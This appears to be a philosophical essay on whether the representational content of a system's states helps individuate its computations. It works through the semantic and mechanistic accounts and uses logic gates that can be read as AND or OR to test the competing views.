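# Whether representational content can individuate the vehicles of computation in neural and artificial systems

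## What is in dispute: vehicles, contents and computations

Philosophers of computation disagree about whether the meaning of a neuron's or a chip's states helps determine which computation it performs when it changes state. Some hold that it does. Others think that the physics of the system, or the function of its parts, is enough to determine the computation. The disagreement matters outside philosophy because much of cognitive science rests on the hypothesis that the brain computes, and nobody can test that hypothesis without some idea of what counts as a computation and when two computations are the same.

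Suppose that pressing the 7 key on a pocket calculator sets the voltages on four wires to low, high, high, high. This pattern of voltages is a *vehicle*, a physical state or signal on which a computation operates. Its *representational content*, what it stands for, is the number seven. The train of electrical pulses, or spikes, that a nerve cell sends can also be a vehicle, with a content such as "object approaching".

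To *individuate* something is to fix what makes it the particular thing or type it is, and so what counts as the same one again. The voltages on the four wires never repeat exactly. A "high" may be 3.1 volts one minute and 2.9 the next, but engineers still count the two as one state. They might justify this by saying that the rest of the circuit responds to both in the same way, or that both stand for the same digit. Much of the dispute is about which of these makes the two voltages the same state.

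An *abstract computation* is a mathematical object, such as a rule for adding or a Turing machine (an idealised device that reads and writes symbols according to a finite table of instructions). *Physical implementation* is the relation that must hold between an abstract computation and a physical system for the system to count as performing that computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out that mathematicians can prove theorems about abstract computations without asking what this relation is.

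### Three questions

Williams (2023), in *Implementation and Interpretation*, argues that the literature runs three questions together:

- **Implementation:** under what conditions does a physical system implement a given computational structure, meaning an abstract pattern of states and transitions?
- **Interpretation:** which computational process does the system perform? Does it add or multiply, for instance?
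- **Individuation:** what distinguishes systems that compute, such as calculators, from systems that don't, such as rocks and pails of water?

Williams uses "individuation" only for the last of these. Most other writers use it more broadly, to include saying which computation a system performs.

Williams argues that theories which appeal to content mostly address a different question from theories which avoid it. The first kind explains interpretation and the second explains implementation, so on this view they are compatible. The view has some merit. Even Shagrir (2022), whose *The Nature of Physical Computation* is one of the fullest defences of the role of content, agrees that a system can implement a structure without representing anything. He adds only that implementing a structure is not enough for computing.

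But the agreement does not extend to vehicles. Gualtiero Piccinini, the main developer of the mechanistic account described below, wants to explain both what distinguishes computers from everything else and which computation a given computer performs, without appealing to content. He and Shagrir cannot both be right on those two matters.

### How much content is supposed to do

The semantic account holds that representational content is needed, at least in part, to fix what a physical system computes. Its slogan, "no computation without representation", comes from Jerry Fodor, who argued from the 1970s onwards that thinking is computation over inner symbols. The account's first attraction is that it classifies familiar cases correctly. The planets follow a mathematical function in the thin sense that astronomers can describe the solar system with equations, but they don't represent anything,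 whereas the states of an adding machine do. Shagrir makes the same point with stomachs and hurricanes. Content cannot be the only requirement, though, because painting a picture and recording a speech both manipulate representations, and few people would call either a computation.

The slogan commits Fodor only to the view that content distinguishes computing systems from other systems. He denied that content also distinguishes one computation from another. He thought syntax does that, through formal features of symbols comparable to the shapes of letters. Shagrir argues that content distinguishes both computing systems and computations. He also doubts that anyone could sensibly hold that content always sorts computations into kinds while allowing that some computations have no content.

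Shagrir's version treats content as one individuating factor alongside non-semantic ones, and many changes in content make no difference to the computation. If the 0s and 1s in a calculator came to stand for apples and oranges, he would say that the machine was still performing the same computation. On his view, a change in content matters when it alters which physical states belong together as one computational state.

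Defenders also disagree about what sort of content they need. Sprevak (2010) argues in *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation* that it may be of any type. Dewhurst, a critic, quotes him as requiring only "a basic notion of aboutness or reference", with no need for a thinker to do the referring. Others ask whether content depends on the system's environment. For example, two physically identical creatures might live in different places, one near water and the other near a different liquid that looks and tastes the same. Each produces an inner symbol in the presence of its local liquid. Externalists conclude that the creatures are in different computational states, because their symbols stand for different things, but internalists reject this conclusion.

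Frances Egan defends a more austere view, on which vehicles are individuated by *mathematical content*, the arguments and values of the function a system computes, and not by water or anything else in the environment. It is unclear whether this counts as a semantic account. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats it as one, but Shagrir lists Egan among the opponents of such accounts. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir also objects that she has yet to explain what happens when one physical system satisfies several computational descriptions.

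Michael Rescorla thinks that content individuates some computations and not others. He argues in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* that a system implements a computational model if and only if the model describes it accurately, so content matters to implementation only when the model mentions it. His example of a model without content is an elevator controller with four buttons and four states: door open or closed, first floor or second. An ordinary elevator can satisfy that description without representing anything. Shagrir replies that such an elevator implements a structure but computes nothing, and that if it did compute, calling the process computation would add nothing to calling it physical. Part of this disagreement is surely about how widely to use the word "compute".

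Rescorla's example on the other side is the Euclidean algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division. One step is to divide the number in one register, or memory location, by the number in another and store the remainder. Only a machine whose registers stand for numbers can do that. Rescorla imagines two physically identical machines, one in a society that counts in base ten and the other in a society that counts in base thirteen. Each has the numerals "115" and "20" in its registers, and each writes "15". In base ten that is the right remainder. In base thirteen the numerals stand for 187 and 26, so the remainder should be 5, but "15" stands for 18. So only the base-ten machine follows the algorithm.

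A critic can reply that both machines perform the same operation on numerals and that only the people around them do arithmetic. Rescorla thinks this would require rewriting a good deal of computer science, where instructions such as "add 1" don't refer to any notation. He may be right, but the two machines pass through the same voltages in the same order, and an engineer who knew nothing of either society could tell each voltage state from the next. The example therefore gives content a role in specifying which computation takes place, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone needs content to identify the vehicles.

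### Individuating without causing

One objection to this is that meanings do not cause anything. A calculator responds to voltages, and it would respond in the same way if its symbols meant something else or nothing at all. Fodor himself insisted that computational processes apply to symbols in virtue of their form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* illustrates the worry that content is idle with a car's shadow, which moves along the road in a regular pattern although its position at one moment does not affect its position at the next.

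Shagrir accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. He separates the question of which properties drive a process from the question of which properties make it a process of a certain type. In biology, for example, whether an organ is a heart depends roughly on whether its function in its normal environment is to pump blood, but the organ pumps blood because its muscle contracts, not because pumping is its function. Tyler Burge used this comparison to defend psychological kinds that depend on the environment. Similarly, content might help determine that a sequence of voltages is an addition without affecting the voltages. Some philosophers, including Burge and Christopher Peacocke, go further and argue that computation does respond to content, but the semantic account doesn't depend on that claim.

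Another objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that the symbols in a calculator get their meaning from its makers and users. If content helps determine the computation, then what the calculator computes seems to depend on them too. Dewhurst concludes that anyone who wants an objective account of computation should give up the semantic one. Shagrir concedes the dependence for artifacts, but replies that it is still an objective fact which structures a calculator implements, and that the contents of brain states may turn out to be objective as well. He more or less admits that the second claim is a hope about future theories of content.

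### The rivals

The older alternative is the structural mapping account, on which a system computes when its physical states map onto the states of an abstract computation in such a way that the physical transitions mirror the abstract ones. David Chalmers's version requires the mirrored transitions to be causal. The standing objection is that such mappings are so easy to find that the account becomes trivial. A rock warming in the morning sun passes through four temperatures, and if the first and third are labelled 0 and the second and fourth 1, the rock has computed the sequence 0101. John Searle claimed on similar grounds that the wall behind him was running the WordStar word processor, and that a big enough wall would be running every program. Most defenders now require the transitions to hold under other conditions too, which rules out the rock, because in the evening the same rock at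 the same temperature would cool. Piccinini argues in *Does Computation Require Representation?* that even these stronger versions imply that nearly everything computes something. In 2024 he and Neal Anderson proposed a tighter restriction, that a physical state must provide exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the abstract state it maps onto. The rock fails this too, because its temperature also indicates which of the two 0s it has reached.

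In the mechanistic account that Piccinini (2008) proposes in *Computation without Representation*, functional properties individuate computational states, and a mechanistic explanation can specify those properties without mentioning meaning. A computing system is a mechanism with the function of processing vehicles by a rule that responds only to certain differences between parts of the vehicles. Rocks do not compute because their parts have no functions. Stomachs do have functions, but digestion depends on particular chemicals, whereas a computation could run in silicon or in nerve cells. For brains, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains, the claim is that one of their biological functions is to manipulate properties such as the rate or timing of nerve impulses. The account also allows for error. A calculator with a faulty chip that displays the wrong sum has failed to do what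 it is for, while on a purely causal account it has correctly computed some other function. Shagrir replies that the account now depends almost entirely on the notion of function, and that Piccinini has not shown why the relevant function should be a mathematical operation and not the task of representing something in the world.

### Two tests

An example supports the semantic account of vehicles only if content settles something in it that nothing else does. The calculator does not clearly pass this test, because an engineer can already tell from the response of the surrounding circuits which voltages count as high. Cases of *indeterminacy* are more promising. In these, one physical system satisfies the descriptions of several different computations at once, as a logic gate can when engineers are free to choose which voltage counts as 1. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), in *Teleofunction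 in the Service of Computational Individuation*, single out the indeterminacy that comes from dividing a system's physical states into types. Content is most likely to be indispensable in cases of this kind. But if the system's function or its connections to its surroundings would pick out the same division, content is at most a convenient way of describing it.

The other test is whether anyone can establish the content without already assuming an account of the computation. This is easy for a calculator, because the digits are printed on its keys. For neurons, researchers have to work out what the activity represents, and some theories of content tell them to do so by looking at the activity's computational role. Piccinini argues that combining such a theory with the semantic account is circular, because content and computation would then depend on each other. Shagrir replies that the semantic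 account survives as long as a theory of content can explain representation in other terms, such as causal links to the environment or evolutionary history. He acknowledges that no existing theory of mental content is fully satisfactory.

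## A logic gate that can be read as AND or as OR

The standard example of indeterminacy is a logic gate, a small circuit that takes in one or more voltages and puts out another. *Long-arm functional individuation of computation* (Fresco, 2021) describes a gate that works with two voltage ranges, 1–3 volts and 4–6 volts. Its output is in the high range when both inputs are, and in the low range otherwise. The first three columns of the table show this behaviour, and the last two show two ways of reading it.

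| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high counts as 1 | If low counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 V | 1–3 V | 1–3 V | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| 1–3 V | 4–6 V | 1–3 V | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 4–6 V | 1–3 V | 1–3 V | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

If high voltages count as 1, the gate computes AND, whose value is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If low voltages count as 1, the same gate computes OR, whose value is 1 when at least one input is 1. Engineers call these conventions positive and negative logic, and either works as long as the rest of the machine uses the same one. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, in *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, credit the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz with a similar example from about 1950.

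### The rule behind the two readings

Swapping the labels has a predictable effect on any gate. Suppose that a gate computes the function f when high counts as 1, and that someone who counts low as 1 wants to know what it will give for the inputs x and y. In the old labels those inputs are not-x and not-y. The gate's output for them, still in the old labels, is f(not-x, not-y), and translating this into the new labels flips it once more. So the function under the new labels is

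f*(x, y) = not-f(not-x, not-y).

Logicians call f* the *dual* of f. The dual of AND is not-(not-x and not-y), which is false only when x and y are both false, so it is OR.

Some functions are their own duals, meaning that they stay the same when the labels 0 and 1 are swapped, and a gate that computes one of these has only one reading. A two-input function has a table with four rows, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are 16 such functions. Swapping the labels exchanges the row for 0, 0 with the row for 1, 1, exchanges the row for 0, 1 with the row for 1, 0, and flips every output. A function therefore stays the same only if the two rows in each pair have opposite outputs. Each pair can meet this condition in two ways, so four functions qualify: x, y, not-x and not-y. Each of them ignores one of its inputs. Fresco and Miłkowski point out in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without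 Biting the Bullet* that the other 12 all change. AND and OR become each other, as do exclusive or, which is true when exactly one input is true, and its negation. Every gate whose output depends on both inputs therefore has two readings.

This count assumes that one convention covers all the wires. If the convention could vary, even a wire that passes a voltage along unchanged would be a NOT gate for somebody who read its two ends by opposite conventions.

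Fresco and colleagues prove that the ambiguity becomes more common among functions in general as the number of inputs grows. One function in four is its own dual when there are two inputs, but only one in 65,536 when there are five. This result is a poor guide to the circuits people actually build, as circuits for adding show. Shagrir has used the example of an AND gate and an exclusive-or gate that share the same two inputs. If the AND gate supplies the twos digit and the other gate the ones digit, the pair adds x and y in binary. After a swap of labels, the same pair computes x + y + 1. But real adding circuits also have a third input, for the digit carried from the previous column, and with that input the swap makes no difference to the sum. Flipping all three inputs turns a total of k into 3 − k, and in two binary digits 3 − k is k with both digits flipped. This circuit, called a full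 adder, therefore adds under either convention, although in the usual design every gate inside it computes a different function after the swap.

### Sprevak's argument and Dewhurst's reply

In *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation*, Mark Sprevak uses a gate of this kind, with inputs and outputs of 0 or 5 volts. Most people would call it an AND gate because they are used to low voltages standing for 0. Nothing about the device requires that convention, and someone used to the opposite one would be equally justified in calling it an OR gate. So there is no fact about which gate it is until something determines whether 5 volts represents 1 or 0. Sprevak concludes that individuating computations requires at least this minimal sort of content. He supports the conclusion with a point about physically different machines. A calculator that runs on electrical signals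 and one that runs on marbles might perform the same calculation. They share no physical inputs or outputs, so Sprevak thinks they are equivalent because the signals and the marbles stand for the same things.

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation without representation*, grants that the voltages don't settle whether a gate is AND or OR, but he holds that they do settle which computation it performs. If Sprevak's gate, A, and another gate, B, whose output is low only when both of its inputs are low, each receive 0 volts and 5 volts, A puts out 0 volts and B puts out 5. A voltmeter can therefore distinguish them without anyone deciding what the voltages mean. In his account, the computation is fully specified by the digits (the types of physical state that the device distinguishes) and the ways the gates transform them. A is an AND gate and B an OR gate if 5 volts counts as 1, and the labels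 are reversed if 0 volts counts as 1. On this view, people add the logic to a computation that is already there. Dewhurst expects many readers to find this very counterintuitive, but he accepts it. In *Rejecting the Received View*, he argues that the voltage is an instance of a digit, not a representation of one.

Dewhurst has the stronger argument about vehicles. The two readings in the table above assign 1 to different states, but they divide the voltages into the same two states. On both readings, 1.2 volts and 2.9 volts are the same state and 5 volts is a different one. Content is used here for *labelling*, which attaches an abstract value to a state that the gate already distinguishes. To show that content is needed for *grouping*, which determines which voltages make up one state, a defender of the semantic account needs a system whose rival readings draw the boundaries between states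 in different places.

Content about the gate's surroundings is not enough even to label it AND or OR. Suppose the inputs come from sensors on two doors, which send a low voltage when the door is open, and a low output rings a bell. The bell rings when either door is open, which sounds like OR, and stays silent only when both are closed, which sounds like AND. Even if everybody agrees that low stands for "open" and high for "closed", someone still has to choose which of the two is the 1. Settling the question would take content on which a voltage stands for a truth value or a number, which is close to what Egan calls mathematical content. It is hard to see what could give the voltages in a door alarm that kind of content except somebody's decision to write the truth table one way rather than the other.

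### What the reply costs

Dewhurst's way of individuating computations has the awkward consequence that gates following the same pattern can perform different computations. If physical transitions fix the computation, and the transition table lists voltages, then a gate that works with 2–4 and 5–7 volts performs a different computation from one that works with 1–3 and 4–6 volts, and from a hydraulic gate that follows the same pattern with streams of water. Fresco extends the point to two AND gates in the same smartphone, made by the same manufacturer from the same blueprint. Their voltage ranges will differ minutely, which is enough to make them computationally distinct on Dewhurst's account.

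Dewhurst anticipated this problem. He concedes that his argument, taken to its extreme, might imply that "no two systems are computationally equivalent", and he is unsure how a mechanist should best respond. One option is to let experts decide which physical properties matter, so that differences in voltage would count but differences in temperature would not. Cardiovascular specialists already do something like this, since no two people's veins and arteries are exactly alike. The other option is to accept that no two machines compute the same thing, which he admits may look like a reductio ad absurdum. He also suggests that the properties that matter are the ones the gates can detect. This seems to me his most promising suggestion, but it only helps if it lets us ignore small differences between gates, and his criterion doesn't specify how to do that.

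Programmers take for granted that one program can run on different chips, and cognitive scientists that different brains can compute the same function. The mechanistic account also depends on this idea, because it distinguishes computing from digesting partly by the range of materials a computation can run in. If moving an operation from silicon to water made it a different computation, that contrast would disappear.

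Shagrir (2018), in *In defense of the semantic view of computation*, turns this into an argument for individuating computation by content. His opponents say we need not choose between the competing descriptions of a device, because computational individuation picks out a more basic structure underneath them. Shagrir replies that this move might undermine the notion of computational equivalence. A defender of content can explain why an electrical gate and a hydraulic gate can be computationally equivalent by saying that their states stand for the same values. But the argument counts against non-semantic accounts in general only if they all undermine equivalence, and Dewhurst's is unusually strict.

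### Keeping equivalence without content

Fresco and Miłkowski think Dewhurst conceded too much. They propose to identify a computing device by the number of different digits it processes, the number of processing units it has, and the way its outputs depend on its inputs within the larger system. The particular voltages do not matter. Their example is a gate with ranges of 0.1–0.5 and 0.6–1.0 volts and a near copy whose ranges begin at 0.11 and 0.61 volts. Both have two digits, one processing unit and the same pattern of inputs and outputs, so they count as computationally identical. A hydraulic gate with that pattern is equivalent to both.

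Equivalent devices are not always interchangeable. IBM's 709 and 7090 computers shared the same logic diagrams, but the 709 used vacuum tubes and the 7090 used transistors, so the 7090 would not work with a tube plugged into it. Fresco and Miłkowski answer that a converter between the two kinds of signal would let even very different machines exchange information, provided it preserved the pattern.

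Dimitri Coelho Mollo has made a similar proposal, in which a digit is a class of inputs that the device treats alike. Fresco worries that one must already have identified the logical function the gate computes to know that 1.32 volts and 2.31 volts belong together, and that one then draws the classes to suit that function. I doubt that this is right for a logic gate. Someone who has never heard of conjunction can hold one input at 5 volts, slowly raise the other from 1 volt to 6, and find two classes of input by noting where the output jumps. The worry is stronger for a neuron, where it is less clear which changes in the output to look for.

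Fresco and Miłkowski's version has a more serious difficulty, which appears when their criteria are applied to gates A and B. Both gates have two digits and one processing unit. Their patterns are also the same apart from a renaming, because each gate has one digit that it outputs only when both inputs have that digit. This digit is the high voltage in gate A and the low voltage in gate B. Inside a single machine the difference is obvious, since both gates work on the same voltages. This is why Fresco and Miłkowski specify the pattern relative to the surrounding system. But a gate that runs on water has no voltages to compare. The same hydraulic gate matches A if a strong flow corresponds to a high voltage, and B if a strong flow corresponds to a low one. Fresco and Miłkowski say that a hydraulic device is equivalent to their electrical one when its pattern corresponds to conjunction, but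 a pattern corresponds to conjunction only under a choice of labels.

They acknowledge part of this. They write that two devices may be equivalent by their criteria even though each can be used to compute more than one function. They also accept that whether a gate serves as an AND gate depends partly on how the surrounding system uses its output. They are willing to call this a kind of semantics, but they consider it harmless because it doesn't explain how a state could stand for anything outside the machine.

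So a mechanist can classify computations without regard to whether a device runs on volts or water, as long as the classification also ignores the difference between AND and OR. Whether this is a real loss depends on what the classification is for. Fresco and colleagues consider explaining a circuit's behaviour by saying that it computes "either AND or OR". They agree that this predicts the behaviour correctly, but they find it less informative than either description alone, and they think a neuroscientist who stopped there would give up too early. They recommend looking for further facts, such as the properties of neighbouring cells, that favour one function over the other. This advice is sensible, and someone who rejects the semantic account can follow it, since facts about neighbouring cells are not obviously facts about content.

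### Whether the labels need an observer

Dewhurst uses Daniel Dennett's example of a vending machine to support the charge that content makes computation depend on an observer. The machine was built to take American quarters, but it also accepts Panamanian quarter-balboas, which have the same size, shape and weight, and either coin switches on the same internal state. Dewhurst argues that whether this state represents a quarter or a quarter-balboa depends on factors outside the machine, such as the country it stands in and the coins it usually receives. He concludes that the state's content is relative to an external observer.

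The conclusion doesn't follow from the example. Where the machine stands and which coins people put into it are facts outside the machine, but they would be the same if nobody wondered what its internal states represented. The argument lacks a distinction that Ma and Kanai (2026) draw in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, between a system's causal relations to things in its environment and a meaning that an interpreter stipulates for it. Only the stipulated meaning depends on an observer in the damaging sense. Sprevak's version of the semantic account likewise relies on content that does not have to come from a thinker. Dewhurst himself describes his case as only the beginning of an argument that representation is relative to observers.

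For the logic gate, however, the charge that people assign the content is fair. Nothing in the history or surroundings of a loose gate on a workbench makes 5 volts stand for "true", and inside a computer it does so by the designers' convention. If the semantic account is to be objective about brains, it has to rest on content that nobody assigned, so the AND/OR gate, whose content is entirely assigned, is a poor model for it. This is a reason for caution in using the example to support either side.

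### The gate in the dispute over conscious machines

The same example appeared in a 2026 debate about whether a computer could be conscious. Lerchner's *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026) argues against computational functionalism, the view that experience arises from the right abstract organisation, whatever the system is made of. His premise is that physical quantities are continuous and that symbols exist only after an experiencing agent, a "mapmaker", has divided those quantities into a finite set of meaningful states. Bishop and Nasuto's *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends this premise with the 0-volt and 5-volt gate, and directs it against the mechanistic account in particular. They accept that natural selection can give a part of an animal a function, but they say the gate establishes that this doesn't settle what counts as an input, or which physical states count as which computational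 ones. The gate supports a narrower claim, because both readings use the same two physical states and the observer chooses only what to call them.

Ma and Kanai's defence of "intrinsic computational functionalism" centres on this separation. On their view, any computational property that matters to consciousness must belong to the system regardless of what anyone calls its states. They concede that labels are arbitrary and that a scientist has to choose where the system ends, which variables to measure and which interventions to consider. But they argue that these choices, unlike labels, can turn out to be wrong. No experiment could show that it is wrong to call the high voltages in Fresco's gate 0. But someone who put the boundary at 2 volts, and so classed 2.5 volts with 5, would find that two "high" inputs sometimes produce an output of 5 volts and sometimes one below 3.

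The companion paper, *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (Kanai and Ma, 2026), adds a requirement that the states in a computational description must be distinctions that make a causal difference in the system itself. It also gives an exact test for sameness of state: two physical states count as one if they would lead to the same outputs under every possible sequence of later inputs. If the only outputs that matter are "high" and "low", then 1.2 volts and 2.9 volts at the gate's input are one state by this test. A sensitive enough voltmeter might find a slight difference between the outputs they produce, and then the test would separate them. The result therefore depends on an earlier decision about which differences in the output matter. In an ordinary computer, the next gate settles this without an observer, because it responds in one way to any low voltage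 and in another way to any high one. It is much less clear what would settle it if a gate responded differently to three ranges of voltage and the device after it could treat the middle range as either high or low.

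## A gate with three voltage levels and the argument that only content can settle its states

Shagrir's main argument for the semantic account rests on a gate of exactly this kind. Shagrir describes a device with two inputs and one output that distinguishes three ranges of voltage. If both inputs are above 7 volts, it puts out 7–10 volts. If both are under 3 volts, it puts out 0–3 volts. Any other combination makes it put out 4–6 volts. An engineer who wants to use it as an ordinary logic gate has to sort the three levels into two, and the middle level can go either way. (The table omits combinations that differ only in which input is which.)

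| Inputs | Output | If middle counts with low | If middle counts with high |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

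Grouping middle with low makes the device an AND gate, and grouping middle with high makes it an OR gate. High is 1 and low is 0 in both cases, so the difference doesn't come from swapping the labels. It comes from whether 5 volts counts as the same state as 2 volts or as 8 volts, which leaves open what the vehicles are as well as how to label them.

The device limits how its three levels can be sorted into two. Grouping low with high and leaving middle by itself fails because two low inputs give a low output while a low and a high input give a middle one, so inputs of the same types would produce outputs of different types. The two groupings that work are also very different from the arbitrary mapping that makes a warming rock compute 0101. Each joins neighbouring voltages, applies the same rule to inputs and outputs, and holds for every combination of inputs. Shagrir claims only that some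 physical systems implement more than one computation, not that every system implements all of them.

The device in this example treats high and low symmetrically, so someone who groups middle with high and then calls low 1 gets AND again. Whether the device computes AND or OR therefore still depends partly on which group is labeled 1. Two of Shagrir's other gates avoid this problem. One puts out high when exactly one input is high, low when both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. It is an exclusive-or gate if middle is grouped with low and an OR gate if middle is grouped with high, and no swap of labels turns exclusive or into OR. The other gate puts out whichever of its two inputs is lower. It computes AND on both groupings, but when both inputs are at the middle level, it maps 0 and 0 to 0 on one grouping and 1 and 1 to 1 on the other. So even people who agree on the function can disagree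 about which state the gate is in.

The ambiguity carries over to larger circuits. Suppose the AND/OR device and the exclusive-or/OR device replace the AND and exclusive-or gates of the two-input adding circuit, and both inputs are high. The outputs are high and middle. If middle counts with low, that is 1 and 0, the binary numeral for two, and the circuit has added 1 and 1. If middle counts with high, the circuit is a pair of OR gates, and both output 1. Shagrir thinks that for any automaton (an abstract machine, such as a network of logic gates) engineers could in principle build a device that implements both it and another automaton with the same number of gates.

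### The master argument

Shagrir calls the argument he builds on this device the "master argument" for the semantic account. It goes as follows:

1. A physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify what the system computes, we may count one of these automata in one context and another in a different context.
3. So something must determine which automaton counts in a given context.
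4. That something is, at least in part, the content of the system's states.
5. Therefore content helps to individuate computations.

Shagrir notes in the abstract of *In defense of the semantic view of computation* that his main critics accept premise 1. Dewhurst and Coelho Mollo reject premise 2 because they think the device has a single, more basic computational structure, so nobody has to choose between AND and OR. Piccinini accepts the argument as far as step 3 but rejects premise 4, as do Fresco and his co-authors for a somewhat different reason. Egan also rejects premise 4 and denies that the examples leave anything undetermined.

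Shagrir supports premise 2 by comparing two machines that add. One is the circuit made of three-level gates, which can also be read as a pair of OR gates. The other cannot be read that way. As long as people use both machines for addition, we would call them computationally equivalent. If someone then used the three-level machine for a task that relied on its OR reading, we would no longer say the two were doing equivalent things.

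One could object that classifying a system by its computation requires no further fact, just as a piece of wood and a piece of metal can have the same temperature without anything singling out temperature from their other properties. Shagrir agrees that this is true of implementation. If both machines implement the adding automaton, they share that property and nothing more is needed. But he thinks classifying computations is different, because we can decline to count an automaton that the system does implement. This makes premise 2 a claim about our practice of classifying, and someone who thinks the practice is mistaken is unlikely to be persuaded by it.

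Shagrir begins his case for premise 4 by ruling out the device's internal properties, since the same voltages support both groupings. He then argues that content can favour one grouping over the other. If low and middle outputs both stand for apples and high outputs stand for oranges, the device falls under AND. If it moves to surroundings where middle outputs stand for oranges, it falls under OR. As with the calculator's 0s and 1s, he thinks the particular contents make no difference so long as the same voltages share a content.

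With this qualification, the semantic account doesn't have to count a new computation every time the subject matter changes, but it also becomes easier to challenge. If content contributes only by sorting three voltage ranges into two groups, then any other fact that sorted them the same way would do just as well. Premise 4 is true only if there is no such fact, or at least none as good.

The argument also applies only to systems whose states have content. Shagrir admits that it is consistent with a mixed view, on which content individuates the computations of systems that have it but not those of other systems. He leaves it to defenders of that view to say what resolves the ambiguity when there is no content. In a note to *In defense of the semantic view of computation* about internal states without content, he answers that nothing does and that the system's computational identity is "truly"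 indeterminate.

### One more basic function

The device appears to compute a function with three values rather than AND or OR. Dewhurst treats it as he treats the ordinary gate, except that the table of voltages has three types of digit instead of two. Coelho Mollo replaces the voltages with arbitrary labels, say A, B and C, each standing for a class of inputs that the device responds to in the same way. He calls the resulting table the device's functional profile and holds that any device with the same profile performs the same computation, whether it runs on electricity or water. On his view, the names "AND" and "OR" belong to a separate, logical level of description. He concedes that facts about content or surroundings may be necessary at that level, but denies that computations are individuated there.

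Even given the three-valued table, describing the gate as AND or OR can add generality. Suppose the output runs to a motor that starts at 6.5 volts. The table and the motor's threshold together imply that the motor runs only when both inputs are high, so describing the gate as AND adds nothing to that prediction. The AND description is also less specific, because it doesn't distinguish a 0 at 2 volts from a 0 at 5 volts. But an ordinary two-level AND gate in the same place would start the motor on the same occasions, and the AND description captures what the two gates have in common. Their three-valued and two-valued tables put them in different classes.

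Shagrir argues for this point with the example of a batch of factory sensors that all do their job by implementing the same automaton. Years later, somebody discovers that some of them also implement a second automaton and others a third. Shagrir thinks nobody would conclude that the factory had been making computationally different sensors all along. But if classification always follows the most basic structure, they were different from the start. On that view, a gate would count as a new type merely because it turned out to respond differently to 0–1 volts and 1.5–3 volts.

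Coelho Mollo accepts that, on his account, a three-level device and a two-level device are never computationally equivalent, though they can be logically equivalent. He says this is "as it should be", since the three-level device can carry out more logical and mathematical functions. He counts every class of input that the device is sensitive to, whether or not the rest of the system uses the differences between them. He could have softened this, because he already holds that the purpose of the wider system helps determine which differences between its parts are relevant, and a motor with a single threshold ignores the difference between low and middle voltages.

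So both sides can agree that AND explains when the motor runs, but they disagree about whether that makes it a computational description. Shagrir has the better case on usage. Neuroscientists explain how a brainstem network turns eye-velocity signals into eye-position signals by saying that it computes an integral, and they regard this as a computational explanation whatever finer structure the network has. But usage doesn't settle what the vehicles are. Coelho Mollo can accept the neuroscientists' use of "computational" and still maintain that the gate has three states, two of which have the same effect on the motor. This seems right for the gate as Shagrir describes it.

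The appeal to basic structure works less well for devices that don't settle into a few stable levels. The three-level gate has an obvious basic structure because its output always falls in one of three ranges, with gaps between them. A signal that varies continuously can be divided in far more ways, as Shagrir points out, and the finest division that affects the output may be as fine as the physics allows. If it is, no two devices will share a basic structure unless something determines which differences are too small to count. A defender who appeals to the rest of the system to determine this has accepted that context helps to fix the computation, which is most of premise 2.

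### Functions that reach outside the device

Piccinini accepts that the device's context matters but denies that the context has to supply content. He appeals to *wide functions*, which depend partly on how a system is connected to its surroundings. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, gives the definition behind this view, on which a part has a function if it plays a causal role that regularly contributes to a goal of organisms. A heart both pumps blood and makes a noise, but only the pumping contributes to survival. Applied to computation, the idea is to find which of the automata a device implements does something useful in the device's surroundings. Piccinini thinks the relevant surroundings are nearby. For artificial systems they are things such as keyboards and displays, and for nervous systems they extend only to the sensory receptors and muscle fibres.

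Suppose the three-level gate drives an arm that moves when the output is high and stays still when it is middle or low. Because middle and low outputs have the same effect on the arm, the gate computes AND, and we can establish this without saying what any voltage represents. Shagrir concedes that Piccinini has a point here. He adds that the machinery linking the gate to the arm is irrelevant, since replacing it would leave the computation unchanged as long as the arm still moved on the same occasions.

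Shagrir then supposes we find that high outputs produce a large arm movement, middle outputs a medium one and low outputs none. Whether the gate computes AND or OR now depends on whether the medium movement counts as movement, which is the original problem again. Shagrir argues that we can't define "movement" by its size, because the same function might involve movements of a different size in another system. We also can't define it by the gate's outputs, since how to group those is the question. Nor does it help to say that large movements reach apples while medium ones don't, because medium movements may turn out to reach small apples.

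Fresco and colleagues report Piccinini's answer that computing systems usually perform their "maximal task", the one that uses all their functionally distinct inputs and outputs, so this gate computes the three-valued function. They doubt that this always holds, because the arithmetic unit of a computer processor typically has more inputs than any one of its operations needs, and natural selection doesn't guarantee that organisms use every distinction their parts can make. They are right to doubt the general rule, but the three-valued answer is hard to fault for this particular arm. A gate with three outputs that drives an arm with three positions is a three-position controller, and nothing in the example needs AND or OR to explain it. In a note on Piccinini's reply, Shagrir says that one can add more kinds of movement, but Piccinini could presumably respond with a function that has more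 values.

Shagrir also argues, more tentatively, that content should determine the computation even when wide functions do pick out one automaton. Suppose middle and high outputs both encode oranges and low outputs encode apples, while the arm moves only for high outputs. Grouping the outputs by content then gives OR, whereas grouping them by movement gives AND. To explain how the system sorts things into apples and oranges, we need the OR description, because AND puts middle outputs in the same class as the apples. Shagrir supports giving content priority in such conflicts by pointing out that scientists do offer computational explanations of tasks they describe in terms of content, such as detecting edges.

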